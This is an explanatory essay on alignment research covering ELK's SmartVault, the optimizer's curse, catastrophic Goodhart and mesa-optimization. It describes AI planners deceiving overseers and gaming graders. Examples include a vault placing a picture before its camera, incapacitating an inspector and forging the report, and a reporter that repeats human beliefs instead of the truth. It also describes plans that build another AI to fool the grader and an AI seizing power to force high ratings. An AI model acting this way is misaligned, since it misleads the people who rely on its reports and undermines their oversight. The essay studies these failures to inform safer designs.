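# How a planner can exploit a learned grader, and why a direct translator of an AI's knowledge may not prevent it

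## What are the planner, the grader and the direct translator?

Some AI systems decide what to do by searching over many possible plans. They predict the result of each plan, score the results and carry out the plan with the best score. The planner, which some writers call the actor, generates or searches over plans and picks one. The grader is the function that scores the plans. A programmer can write a grader by hand where success is easy to define, as in chess, but nobody can write down a formula for "the building is secure", so developers train a grader on examples of human judgement. A learned grader will be wrong about some plans. A plan that scores highly because of such an error is called an exploit, or adversarial plan, and the system will carry it out if it has the best score.

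Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed keeping the search as it is and improving the information used to score plans. A model that can predict the result of a complicated plan presumably represents facts internally that its visible forecast leaves out. A reporter is a second model that reads this internal state and answers questions about it. A direct translator is a reporter that answers by translating the predictive model's picture of the world into human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced these ideas and described the problem of training such a reporter. The problem is known as ELK, and its running example is a vault.

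### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can combine in intricate ways to detect and stop robbers. The owner does not know how to operate them, so an AI system runs them. The owner can only watch the room through a camera.

At the centre of the system is the predictor, a learned model. It takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and it outputs the footage it expects the camera to record if the vault carries out that sequence. People look at examples of predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good. The developers train another model to predict those judgements, and this model is the grader. The planner then looks for the action sequence whose forecast earns the best grade:

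```
chosen plan = the a that maximises G( P(o, a) )
```

Here o is the footage so far, a is an action sequence, P is the predictor and G is the grader. Argmax means "the a that maximises", and the word has become shorthand for the whole design.

Christiano and colleagues simplify the search to brute force, in which the planner scores every possible sequence of actions and executes the one with the highest score. A vault with ten on-off switches and twenty moments at which to set them already has 2^200 possible sequences, more than 10^60, which is too many for any computer to score one by one. A more realistic system would train a policy to propose promising actions, or a value function to estimate how well a situation will turn out, or it would search a tree of possibilities using learned rules of thumb. Each of these adds a learned model whose knowledge would also have to be elicited, but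 Christiano and colleagues think the basic picture still holds. They also assume the vault chooses all its actions at once, whereas a real one would act, observe and plan again.

A person could follow some of the action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, so the design has people judge outcomes instead of steps. Its appeal is that the vault can then use defences no human would have thought of. Its weakness is that people judge a forecast of camera footage rather than the diamond itself.

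### A plan that tampers with the camera

Suppose an action sequence lets a robber steal the diamond but leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. An accurate predictor will forecast footage of a diamond safe on its pedestal. An accurate grader will forecast that people approve of such footage, so the plan will score well.

Putting a picture in front of the lens may even score better than an honest defence. Suppose, for illustration, that the best set of traps stops the robber 95 times in 100, while the picture stays in place 999 times in 1,000. If the grade is the chance that the footage ends with a diamond in view, the traps score 0.95 and the picture scores 0.999, so a brute-force search chooses the picture. The forecast is right, and so is the grader's estimate of what people would think of the footage. But people would draw the wrong conclusion from the footage, and the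 grader reproduces their error.

A commenter on ARC's announcement of the report described the problem as partial observability, the standard term for when observations do not determine the state of the world. Many different rooms produce the same image, so a grader that receives only the image must give them all the same score, including the room with the diamond and the room with the photograph. The commenter pointed out that where controlling the image takes less effort than controlling the room, a system that optimises for approval may control the image instead.

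A popular account, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), describes a mistake in training, where people reward the wrong thing. A thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the lens during a training exercise, the human observer sees a safe diamond and presses the reward lever, and training shifts the AI towards helping thieves tape up photos. In the SmartVault as Christiano and colleagues built it, the mistake can occur when the AI chooses a plan. Even if nobody ever rewarded tampering, the search will find a tampering plan if one is among the options and the grader rates it highest.

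Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps watching one another, or to have more attentive people study the footage. But they won't rely on these measures, which may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, because they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also think it would be an unstable situation if the owner had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. A human inspector who visits the room is another sensor in this sense, and in the worst case the vault incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They also don't want to depend on everyone avoiding systems that pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted results, because if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one.

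### Asking the predictor

Their preferred repair starts from the fact that the predictor has information its forecast doesn't show. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robbery, the predictor has to account for whatever keeps the image in place. If its computation contained no trace of the tampering, it could hardly predict the footage correctly for a long and complicated plan. The predictor's latent knowledge is what it represents internally about a situation, including what its sensor forecast does not show.

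One can think of the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then rendering it as video. The reporter is a second "head", a small output module attached to the same network. It shares the predictor's first stage but outputs answers to questions instead of video. The evaluators can then watch the predicted video and also ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they reject the plan, without having to understand how the robbery worked.

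This discussion depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition. They instead give informal criteria for a clear case. The question should be about something definite in the outside world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. The model should understand how people use the words in the question. Some feature of the model's computation should also correlate robustly with the fact in question, and that correlation should help to cause the model's good predictions. For example, a predictor meets all these criteria if it correctly forecasts footage of a diamond on the basis that the plan puts a fake on the pedestal.

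They restrict themselves to such clear cases and call this "narrow" elicitation. Swapping the diamond for a fake in seconds counts as an undetectable robbery. Exchanging its atoms one at a time for other carbon atoms over many years is a borderline case, which they set aside. The method of theft can still be very strange. In a comment on ARC's announcement, Cotra explained that a robbery would count even if the robber used technology no human could follow with the AI's help, because people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone.

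### Two reporters, two Bayes nets

A reporter can arrive at its answers in different ways, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model. Each node stands for a variable, such as "Is the door open?", and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Given the values of some nodes, one can work out probabilities for the rest.

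Suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. Its nodes include the action sequence, the first part of the video, the second part of the video, and possibly many others in between, ranging from coarse facts such as the presence of a diamond to fine details such as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the actions and the first part of the video to their actual values, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. Suppose also that the people who judge the footage reason with their own Bayes net, which has different nodes. Real neural networks are surely messier, and Christiano and colleagues expect them to mix this kind of inference with shortcuts and other methods. They use the Bayes net as a test case because a training method that fails even here shouldn't be trusted in general.

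Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and leaves with the real one in a pack. In this example, the predictor has a node for every position in space, and each node's value represents what is there. After the swap, those nodes represent glass on the pedestal and the diamond inside the pack. The human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

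The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor, checks which human category it falls under, and sets the human node to "inside a robber's pack". When asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, it answers no. The other reporter, the human simulator, takes only the action sequence and the video from the predictor, including the predicted second part, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. The footage shows a glittering stone on the pedestal throughout, so a person would conclude that the diamond is inside the SmartVault, and the human simulator answers yes to the same question.

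The same question, put to both reporters about some simpler outcomes as well, gives these answers:

| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator: still on the pedestal? | Human simulator: still on the pedestal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber leaves a convincing fake | Diamond apparently in place | No | Yes |

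For readers who find the diamond example too vague, Christiano and colleagues rebuild it in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead. The predictor has learned these rules and holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. People in this world observe only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. They interpret these counts in terms of objects, much as a person infers an apple from a shiny red blob. One type of object, D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. It corresponds to a five-cell pattern called a glider.

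Take the question "What is the probability that object x is at place l at time t?" The two reporters then have exact definitions:

```
direct translator =
  sum over cell histories c of
    p(c) × (1 if c contains the cell pattern for x at l and t, else 0)

human simulator =
  sum over cell histories c of
    p(c) × (probability a human gives to x at l and t
            after seeing the observations that c produces)
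```

Here p(c) is the probability that the predictor gives to history c. Both sums run over the same histories with the same weights, so both reporters use the predictor. They differ in the second factor. The direct translator checks the cells directly, while the human simulator reduces each history to its cell counts and runs human inference on those. If some other arrangement of cells produced the counts of a glider, the human simulator would report a glider with high confidence and the direct translator would not.

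The term "direct translator" has a precise meaning in examples like the Game of Life, where each human object has a known cell pattern. Its meaning is looser in general, because Christiano and colleagues cannot specify what the translating functions should be, or even say why they must exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net makes good predictions because it corresponds to reality in some way, and that the human net corresponds to reality too. On this view, the direct translator combines the two correspondences, mapping the predictor's nodes to the world and then the world to the human nodes.

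### Why the training data fit both

To train a reporter, developers need questions with trustworthy answers. The natural plan is to collect them from easy situations, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell everything that happened from the video and the actions. Some of these situations can include tampering, as long as it is obvious. Developers hope that a reporter that answers every easy question correctly will also answer hard ones honestly. This is reasonable, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate that information.

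But the first two rows of the table are the training data. In every easy case, what a person would believe is true, so the reporters give identical answers and receive identical loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The data therefore favours neither reporter. Their answers differ only in cases like the third row, which people cannot label correctly from the footage.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse because they lead training to favor a human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose the human judge was fooled and gave the wrong answer in 10 of 10,000 training examples. The direct translator's answers differ from all ten of those labels, so it is penalized. A perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and receives no penalty. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* notes that if even one training answer is wrong, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the data,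 while "say what the questioner believes" still does.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that the loss does not rule out the human simulator, not that training would produce it. They consider this reason enough to look further, because they want a method that works even in the worst case. They explore richer data and penalties on the reporter's internal computation, but find no method they trust in every case, and one later reviewer, writing under ARC's announcement, still counted ELK as an open problem. If training did produce the human simulator, the reporter would not help the owner. A plan that fools people would also fool a model of people, so the search would again favour tampering whenever it could deceive a human.

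### Optimising the answers

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, which is whether developers set the right objective for a system, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained system pursues that objective. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of an outer alignment failure in which Cakey, an AI trained on scores from 1 to 10 for how delicious its cakes are, eventually seizes power and forces people to rate every cake a 10. In terms of planners and graders, outer alignment requires a grader that gives high scores to plans that are good, and inner alignment requires a planner that seeks high scores. A grader-optimizer is an agent whose final aim is a high score from a grader, rather than what the score was meant to track.

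Christiano and colleagues hope ELK will help mainly with outer alignment, though they expect it to help with inner alignment as well. They want to use the reporter's answers in a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. In the SmartVault, the planner could then search as hard as before with no incentive to undermine the sensors, because the score would depend on what the predictor represents about the diamond, not just on how the footage looks.

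Their standard of success, however, concerns honesty. A trained model passes if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some alternative. The reporter's answers are therefore judged against the predictor's model of the world, even if that model is wrong. They set aside several topics, including the incentives of powerful optimisers and Goodharting, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. They expected some of these to come up again in solving ELK. A search over very many plans also tends to select one whose score is too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse. So even if training did produce the direct translator, a planner might not be able to optimise its answers safely.

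## Why does searching over more plans find the grader's mistakes?

A planner that picks the plan with the highest score will tend to pick good plans, but it will also tend to pick plans that the grader overrates. It helps to split the score into those two parts:

```
U = V + X
```

U is a plan's score, V is its true value, and X is the grader's error, which is positive when the grader overrates the plan. The planner has access only to U. In the SmartVault, putting a picture in front of the camera has a low V and a large X, while a set of working traps can reach nearly the same score with a high V and almost no error.

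### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the grader is unbiased, meaning that its error on any particular plan averages zero. Its error on the chosen plan will still average more than zero, because a plan is more likely to come top if the grader overrates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the everyday example of a shopper whose chosen supermarket queue moves more slowly than expected.

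Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the plan with the highest score and b the plan with the highest true value. Then:

```
U(c) − V(c)  ≥  U(c) − V(b)     because V(b) ≥ V(c)
             ≥  U(b) − V(b)     because U(c) ≥ U(b)
```

The left side of the first line is the error on the chosen plan, c, and the last expression is the error on the truly best plan, b. The grader's errors don't affect which plan is truly best, so the error on b averages zero. The error on c therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the grader's errors ever give another plan the highest score.

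The effect is large even with a few options. In an example from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, every option has the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest-scoring option's score exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

Overrating is worst when the options are equally good, because there is no real difference for the grader to detect. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the grader will usually pick it because it is better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports new results for a simulation of three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart, replacing earlier results affected by a programming error. With gaps of one standard deviation, the winner is overrated by 0.54, not the 0.22 first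 published, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figure falls to 0.07.

It also matters whether the errors are shared. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst will choose an overrated option. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen option's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so on average the analyst is not disappointed. A grader that overrates every plan by the same amount therefore doesn't change which plan is chosen. Errors are dangerous when they affect some plans and not others, as when the grader overrates plans that tamper with the camera.

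### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which is to treat the score as evidence about a plan's value. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any scores, and a distribution for the scores that a plan of given value might receive. Bayes' rule then gives the average true value of a plan with a given score, and the analyst ranks plans by that average. If both distributions are normal, the formula is:

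```
corrected score = m + [ s² / (s² + e²) ] × (U − m)
```

m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error. The correction moves every score towards the mean, and moves it further where the grader is less reliable. This removes the curse because each corrected score is already the expected true value given everything the analyst has seen. Picking the largest corrected score uses no further information, so it can't introduce a new bias.

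If the grader is equally reliable on every plan, the correction lowers the analyst's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. When reliability varies, the correction can also change which plan ranks highest. For example, suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Plan A scores 3 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its corrected score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Plan B scores 5, but it is an odd plan whose error has a standard deviation of 2, so its corrected score is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The correction therefore puts A ahead of B.

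The correction depends on having the right distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get them. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that the error on plan B has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as for plan A. The correction then gives B a score of 4, and B wins although its expected true value is still 1. A mistake like this would be bad luck with three options, but a search over millions will find plans for which the assumed error is much too small, and their corrected scores will be among the highest. The curse therefore applies to the corrected scores too, because they also contain errors.

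One can estimate the prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In such an analysis, the data help to determine the prior's parameters. This works well for ordinary plans. But a sample of ordinary plans provides very little information about a kind of plan that turns up once in a million, and a large search will find such plans.

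### A mild case and a severe one

The curse makes the winning plan's score too high, but the plan may still be a good choice, and the extra search may still have been worthwhile.

Suppose that a plan's true value and the grader's error are independent, and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the score's variance, so on average each accounts for half of that score, or about 2.3.

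Half of the chosen plan's score is error, but the plan is still far better than a random one, whose expected value is 0. A perfect grader would have done only somewhat better, at 3.2. Even if the errors were three times as spread out as the true values, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would have an expected true value of about 1.0 and an expected error of about 9, so it would be greatly overrated but still worth choosing. More search also keeps helping, though with diminishing returns. When errors and true values are equally spread out, the highest-scoring of a million plans has an expected true value of about 3.4.

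Now add a rare kind of failure. Suppose that one plan in a million fools the grader completely, so that it outscores every honest plan, although it is worth no more than an average one. If the planner draws N plans at random, the chance that at least one of them is such an exploit is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N
```

The chance that the search finds at least one exploit is about 0.1% for 1,000 plans, 63% for a million, and over 99.99% for ten million. Whenever the search finds an exploit, it picks one. The table gives the expected true value of the chosen plan with and without these exploits. All the other plans keep their standard normal distributions.

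| Plans searched | Expected true value, no exploits | Chance of meeting an exploit | Expected true value, one exploit per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.7 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

A developer who tested this system on searches of 1,000 plans would probably never see a problem, and would find that searching ten times as many plans improved the results. The gain levels off at around 100,000 plans and then disappears, while the winning plan's score keeps rising. Experiments with learned graders have measured a similar rise and fall.

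The turning point comes sooner if exploits do harm. If each exploit has a true value of −100 instead of 0, the expected value is 2.2 for a search of 1,000 plans, 1.7 for 10,000, and about −7 for 100,000.

The Bayesian correction does not help here unless the analyst already knows about the exploits. Suppose exploits score 10. An analyst who assumes that everything is normally distributed, and that the grader is equally reliable on all plans, will halve every score. The exploit drops to 5, the best honest plan among ten million drops from about 7.5 to 3.7, and the exploit still ranks first. If the analyst knew that one plan in a million was an exploit, a score of 10 would be nearly conclusive evidence against a plan, because fewer than one honest plan in a trillion would score that high. But this requires knowing how common exploits are and what scores they get, and if the analyst knew that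 much about the grader's failures, the developers could probably have repaired some of them.

### The number of plans

An agent can have far more than ten million plans to choose from. If it can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10^20 possible plans, and doubling the number of steps gives 10^40. If one plan in a million is an exploit, the 20-step agent has 10^14 exploits available, and it still has 100,000 if only one plan in 10^15 is an exploit.

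Brute-force search scores every plan, so it will choose an exploit, however rare, if one outscores the best honest plan. A practical planner can't score 10^20 plans, but it uses the scores it has seen to search toward plans that score higher. It may therefore reach an exploit that a random sample of the same size would almost certainly have missed.

A large plan space can lead to exploits only when the grader's rule is approximate, as any rule learned from examples of human judgement will be. By contrast, a program that checks whether a list is in alphabetical order gives the right answer however many lists it receives, because its rule is correct for all of them.

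Critics question whether open-ended tasks make the problem worse. They argue that if the grader only evaluates plans the planner imagines, the open-endedness of the task has little effect on the grader's chances of being fooled. The usual reply is that more can happen in an open-ended world, so the grader has to handle a wider range of inputs. It would be hard to arrange the pieces in a computer game so that a human judge felt compelled to give an absurdly high rating, but easier to do this with a real situation that played on the judge's particular fears and memories. This reply seems right to me only if the grader takes in those details. A grader that sees a narrow summary of each plan may be harder to manipulate in this way but easier to mislead in others.

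Most everyday decisions involve few plans and small errors. Someone choosing between three research projects might be in a bad mood while considering the second and unfairly reject it. This mistake matters, but three options are unlikely to include one on which the person's judgement fails completely.

### Light and heavy tails

The mild and severe cases differ in how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this difference into a set of theorems. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows:

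```
e^(tx) × P(X > x)  →  infinity   as x grows, for every t > 0
```

The normal distribution is light-tailed because its extremes become rare very quickly. Power-law distributions are heavy-tailed. When heavy-tailed terms add up to a large total, the total usually comes from one enormous term rather than several fairly large ones.

The theorem that fits plan search best concerns a planner that picks at random among plans scoring above some threshold t. The best of many independent random plans also fits this description, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. The theorem assumes that:

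- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that for two independent draws of X, the chance that their sum exceeds a large x is about twice the chance that a single draw does.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X: for some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these assumptions:

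```
E[ V | X + V ≥ t ]  →  E[V]     as t → infinity
```

As the planner selects for higher and higher scores, the expected true value of its choice falls back to that of a plan picked at random, so the search gains nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Suppose the chance that the grader's error exceeds x is 1/x² for x above 1, which is a power law, and compare two plans whose true values are 0 and 2. To pass a threshold of 100, the worse plan needs an error of at least 100 and the better plan needs at least 98. The better plan is only about 4% more likely to pass, and at a threshold of 1,000 it is only 0.4% more likely. Passing a very high threshold is therefore almost no evidence that a plan is good. If the errors instead follow a standard normal distribution, the better plan is about 80 million times more likely to pass a threshold of 10, because it needs an error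 of 8 rather than 10.

The companion theorem covers errors of the second kind. It still assumes that V and X are independent, and it requires that P(X > t+1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, which is true of normal errors. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected true value of the plans above the threshold rises with the threshold, as in the mild case, and grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a learned reward model, the grader, rates highly. Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the model they started with, hoping to keep the model to outputs that the grader scores accurately. This can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, because the model can behave almost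 exactly as before and only very occasionally produce an output whose score is hugely wrong.

With the power law above, an error over 10,000 has a chance of one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in 1,000 adds about 20 to the average score, because errors over 10,000 average 20,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.01. Raising the chance of an error over a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 20 at a divergence below 0.0002. By favoring ever larger, rarer errors, a model can reach any average score with a KL penalty that shrinks toward zero, while its usefulness stays at the level of the original model. If true value and error are instead independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true value grow without limit.

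### Are real errors this well behaved?

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores given by two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random strings could have been either light-tailed or heavy-tailed. They then searched for unusually high-scoring strings with an optimisation method developed for getting round language models' safety training. The strings it found had only modestly high scores and were extremely unlikely to occur. A model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would raise its average score by two or three hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence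 of more than 13.

This is some evidence that these graders' errors are light-tailed, but it doesn't rule out a severe case. A sample of 30,000 token strings, out of more than 10^2000 possible, would almost certainly miss a failure as rare as one in a million. The search for high scores went further into the tail but also covered only a tiny part of the space. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger search might find worse errors.

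Keeping a grader's scores within fixed limits, for example by having it output a probability, also rules out heavy tails. This prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but the planner can still choose an exploit. The SmartVault's scores ran only from 0 to 1, and its planner still chose the picture. Limits can also do harm where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A share-trading system with a fixed maximum and minimum reward has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

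A more serious gap is the assumption that value and error are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, and they suspect that this is why earlier experiments found true performance falling under optimisation even though the errors look light-tailed. They also show that it isn't enough for errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of true value. In their example, true values are standard normal, and the grader makes no errors on plans whose value lies below −1 or above 1. On the middling plans it makes unbiased normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors meet both conditions, yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling plans, because errors with a standard deviation of 2 produce extreme scores more often than true values with a standard deviation of 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true value as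 0. A direct calculation gives 1, since the better middling plans still have an advantage, but on either figure more search eventually stops raising the expected true value and rarely selects the excellent plans.

Tampering plans also violate the assumption that the grader's error is independent of a plan's true value. When a robber defeats the vault's traps and leaves a convincing picture, the same actions make the error large and the true value low. For such plans, the relevant question is whether a bad plan can outscore the best good one, and you can't determine that from an average over typical plans.

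### What an exploit might look like

Suppose an AI's job is to make diamonds, and its planner searches over every plan the AI could carry out in the next hundred years. Someone has to choose the grader that scores those plans.

One extravagant way to grade plans is to simulate a group of people, give them AI assistance, and let them think about each plan for 5,000 years before writing down how many diamonds it will produce. Even this careful evaluation could fail, because the people have to read the plan, and human minds are not secure against every possible input. Among so many long action sequences, there may be one that impairs the readers' thinking as they consider it, leading them to stop early and write down a huge number. The AI does not have to carry out the plan for this to happen.

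Sensible evaluators could protect themselves by spending the first 4,999 years improving their own thinking and their AI helpers, and then refusing to look at any plan they couldn't safely assess. This would surely rule out many exploits. But the decision to refuse a plan is now part of the grader, and brute-force search will test that decision on every possible plan.

The opportunities for error are easier to see in a simpler grader, which uses a predictive model to work out the state of the world a hundred years from now and then counts the diamonds with a simple formula. It may be easier to have many diamonds present on the day of the count than to keep them over time. The predictive model may be wrong about some plans, and the search will favour plans for which it predicts too many diamonds. The formula may also give a higher score to some arrangement of matter that nobody would call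 a diamond than to real diamonds.

To avoid the crude formula, developers might use a concept of "diamond" that the AI has learned, much like a person's, and score each plan by how strongly its predicted future activates that concept. The concept would work well on ordinary stones. But the planner searches for whatever activates it most, which could be an object that no one thought to include in training. A diamond collector can have the same imperfect concept without ever searching for the object most likely to fool them.

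Replacing diamonds with a simpler goal doesn't obviously help. People know what it means to pick five flowers, but a planner that maximises a grader's score for picking five flowers can still search for plans that mislead the grader. Adding an alarm that gives the lowest possible score to suspicious plans, such as one that begins by programming another powerful AI, doesn't help much either. The alarm would need to recognise every suspicious plan, which is the original problem.

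Plans of that last sort could even be the most common exploits. Suppose the agent, which chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps, can fool its grader directly with a particular sequence of 12 actions, or can use a particular sequence of 8 actions to build another AI that will do it. The direct method leaves 8 steps free, so 10^8 plans begin with it. Building the AI leaves 12 steps free, so 10^12 plans begin that way. If all of these plans get the top score and the planner breaks ties at random, it is 10,000 times more likely to build the other AI than to fool the grader directly.

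These are arguments that exploits probably exist, but nobody has produced a plan that would defeat a 5,000-year deliberation. The arguments are strong for a formula that counts diamonds, because the formula clearly differs from the goal. They are weaker for the deliberating group, because they assume that some input would defeat people who have had thousands of years to prepare.

### The exception of a fixed list

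Even people who consider this design hopeless accept one exception. Suppose the grader gives a score of 1 to one exact sequence of actions, such as sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to every other plan. Brute-force search will return only that sequence. The same holds for a list of a thousand approved plans. However many other plans the search considers, none can get a high score by mistake, because the grader only checks whether a plan is on the list.

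The people who wrote the list may still have approved a bad plan, but they would have made that mistake before the search started, and searching a larger space won't uncover more of them. However, the list limits the planner to plans that somebody has already thought of. The SmartVault's owner wanted defences that no human would have devised, and a grader that rewards such defences has to give high scores to plans nobody has checked.

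## Is this a failure of inner alignment, of outer alignment, or reward tampering?

The answer depends on where the grader comes from. Developers may supply it, or a network may form its own evaluation during training. The search may also rely on a learned model whose objective differs from the grader's. The problems that arise in these cases need different fixes, and one system can have several of them.

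### A grader that the developers supply

When the SmartVault's planner chooses to put a picture in front of the camera, the search has done what the developers designed it to do, which is to find the plan with the highest score. The fault is in the objective, so this is a failure of outer alignment.

The same holds if the developers train the planner instead of writing it by hand. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) considers developers who want an AI to make diamonds. They look for a grader that gives high scores to plans that make many diamonds, and then train the planner to care only about those scores. If the training succeeds, the planner is inner-aligned, so it will look for anything that raises the score, including plans that make no diamonds. Better inner alignment makes this search more thorough. Turner is 95% confident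 that any such grader will wrongly give some inputs high scores, because there are exponentially many plans, the planner would be superintelligent, and real tasks lack crisp rules for success.

### An evaluation that the network forms itself

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) originally defined inner and outer alignment, but it was mainly concerned with a different case. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a way to do that was done by its designer, not by the cap. Image classifiers are generally similar, since training has optimised them but they don't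 optimise anything themselves.

Training is an optimizer too, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. The network that performs best may be one that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The system then has two objectives. The base objective is what training uses to compare networks, such as a reward that programmers wrote. The mesa-objective is what the network uses to compare its own options. Nobody writes the mesa-objective down, and it can be any internal evaluation that led to good performance in training. Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what the programmers intended, and inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

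For example, suppose programmers train an agent to navigate mazes and give it a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for red things earns the same reward as one that heads for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go skilfully to the red objects. The programmers' reward would correctly give this behaviour 0, but after training the agent's actions depend on its mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

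If the agent also searches over many plans, it can exploit errors in its own evaluation. Suppose it scores each plan by how much red it expects to see, and it can hold a red filter over its camera. Using the filter would score higher than going to any object in the maze. The search would have found an error in the network's internal evaluation, just as the vault's search found one in the developers' grader. The optimizer's curse applies here too, although a network that compares only a few moves at a time is unlikely to find an extreme error.

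In 2019 the evidence that training would produce such networks was indirect. Hubinger and colleagues pointed to TreeQN, a game-playing agent that searches a tree of predicted states to estimate the value of an action, but its designers had built the search in. Other experiments had shown that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, can learn optimisation algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues inferred that a network could learn a whole planning procedure, though they thought the conditions for this were very poorly understood. They also offered human evolution as an analogy, though they did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced brains that plan for other things, as when people decide not to have children.

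If developers could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers, they would have no inner alignment problem. But the SmartVault would still choose the picture, because its developers deliberately built it to search.

### A learned model that guides the search

A practical vault would use a learned policy or value function to guide its search, and Christiano and colleagues would want ELK for each of these models. They don't say that the models would have their own aims, but the maze example suggests how this could happen. Developers would train the policy to propose plans that the grader scores highly, but it might learn to pursue something that merely correlated with high scores.

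Suppose a policy proposes ten plans for a vault each night, and has learned to aim for keeping the doors shut because shut doors went with good scores in training. One night the owner is trapped inside, and all ten plans keep the doors shut. A perfect grader could reject all ten, but it couldn't choose a good plan that the policy never proposed. An imperfect grader could also be exploited. A small random search would probably miss a rare exploit, but a policy that understood the grader could include one among its ten plans every night if the exploit served its aim.

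This would be an inner alignment failure in the policy, in addition to the grader's flaws. Asking the policy what it knows about its proposals might expose the problem, but the developers would then need an honest reporter for the policy as well as for the predictor.

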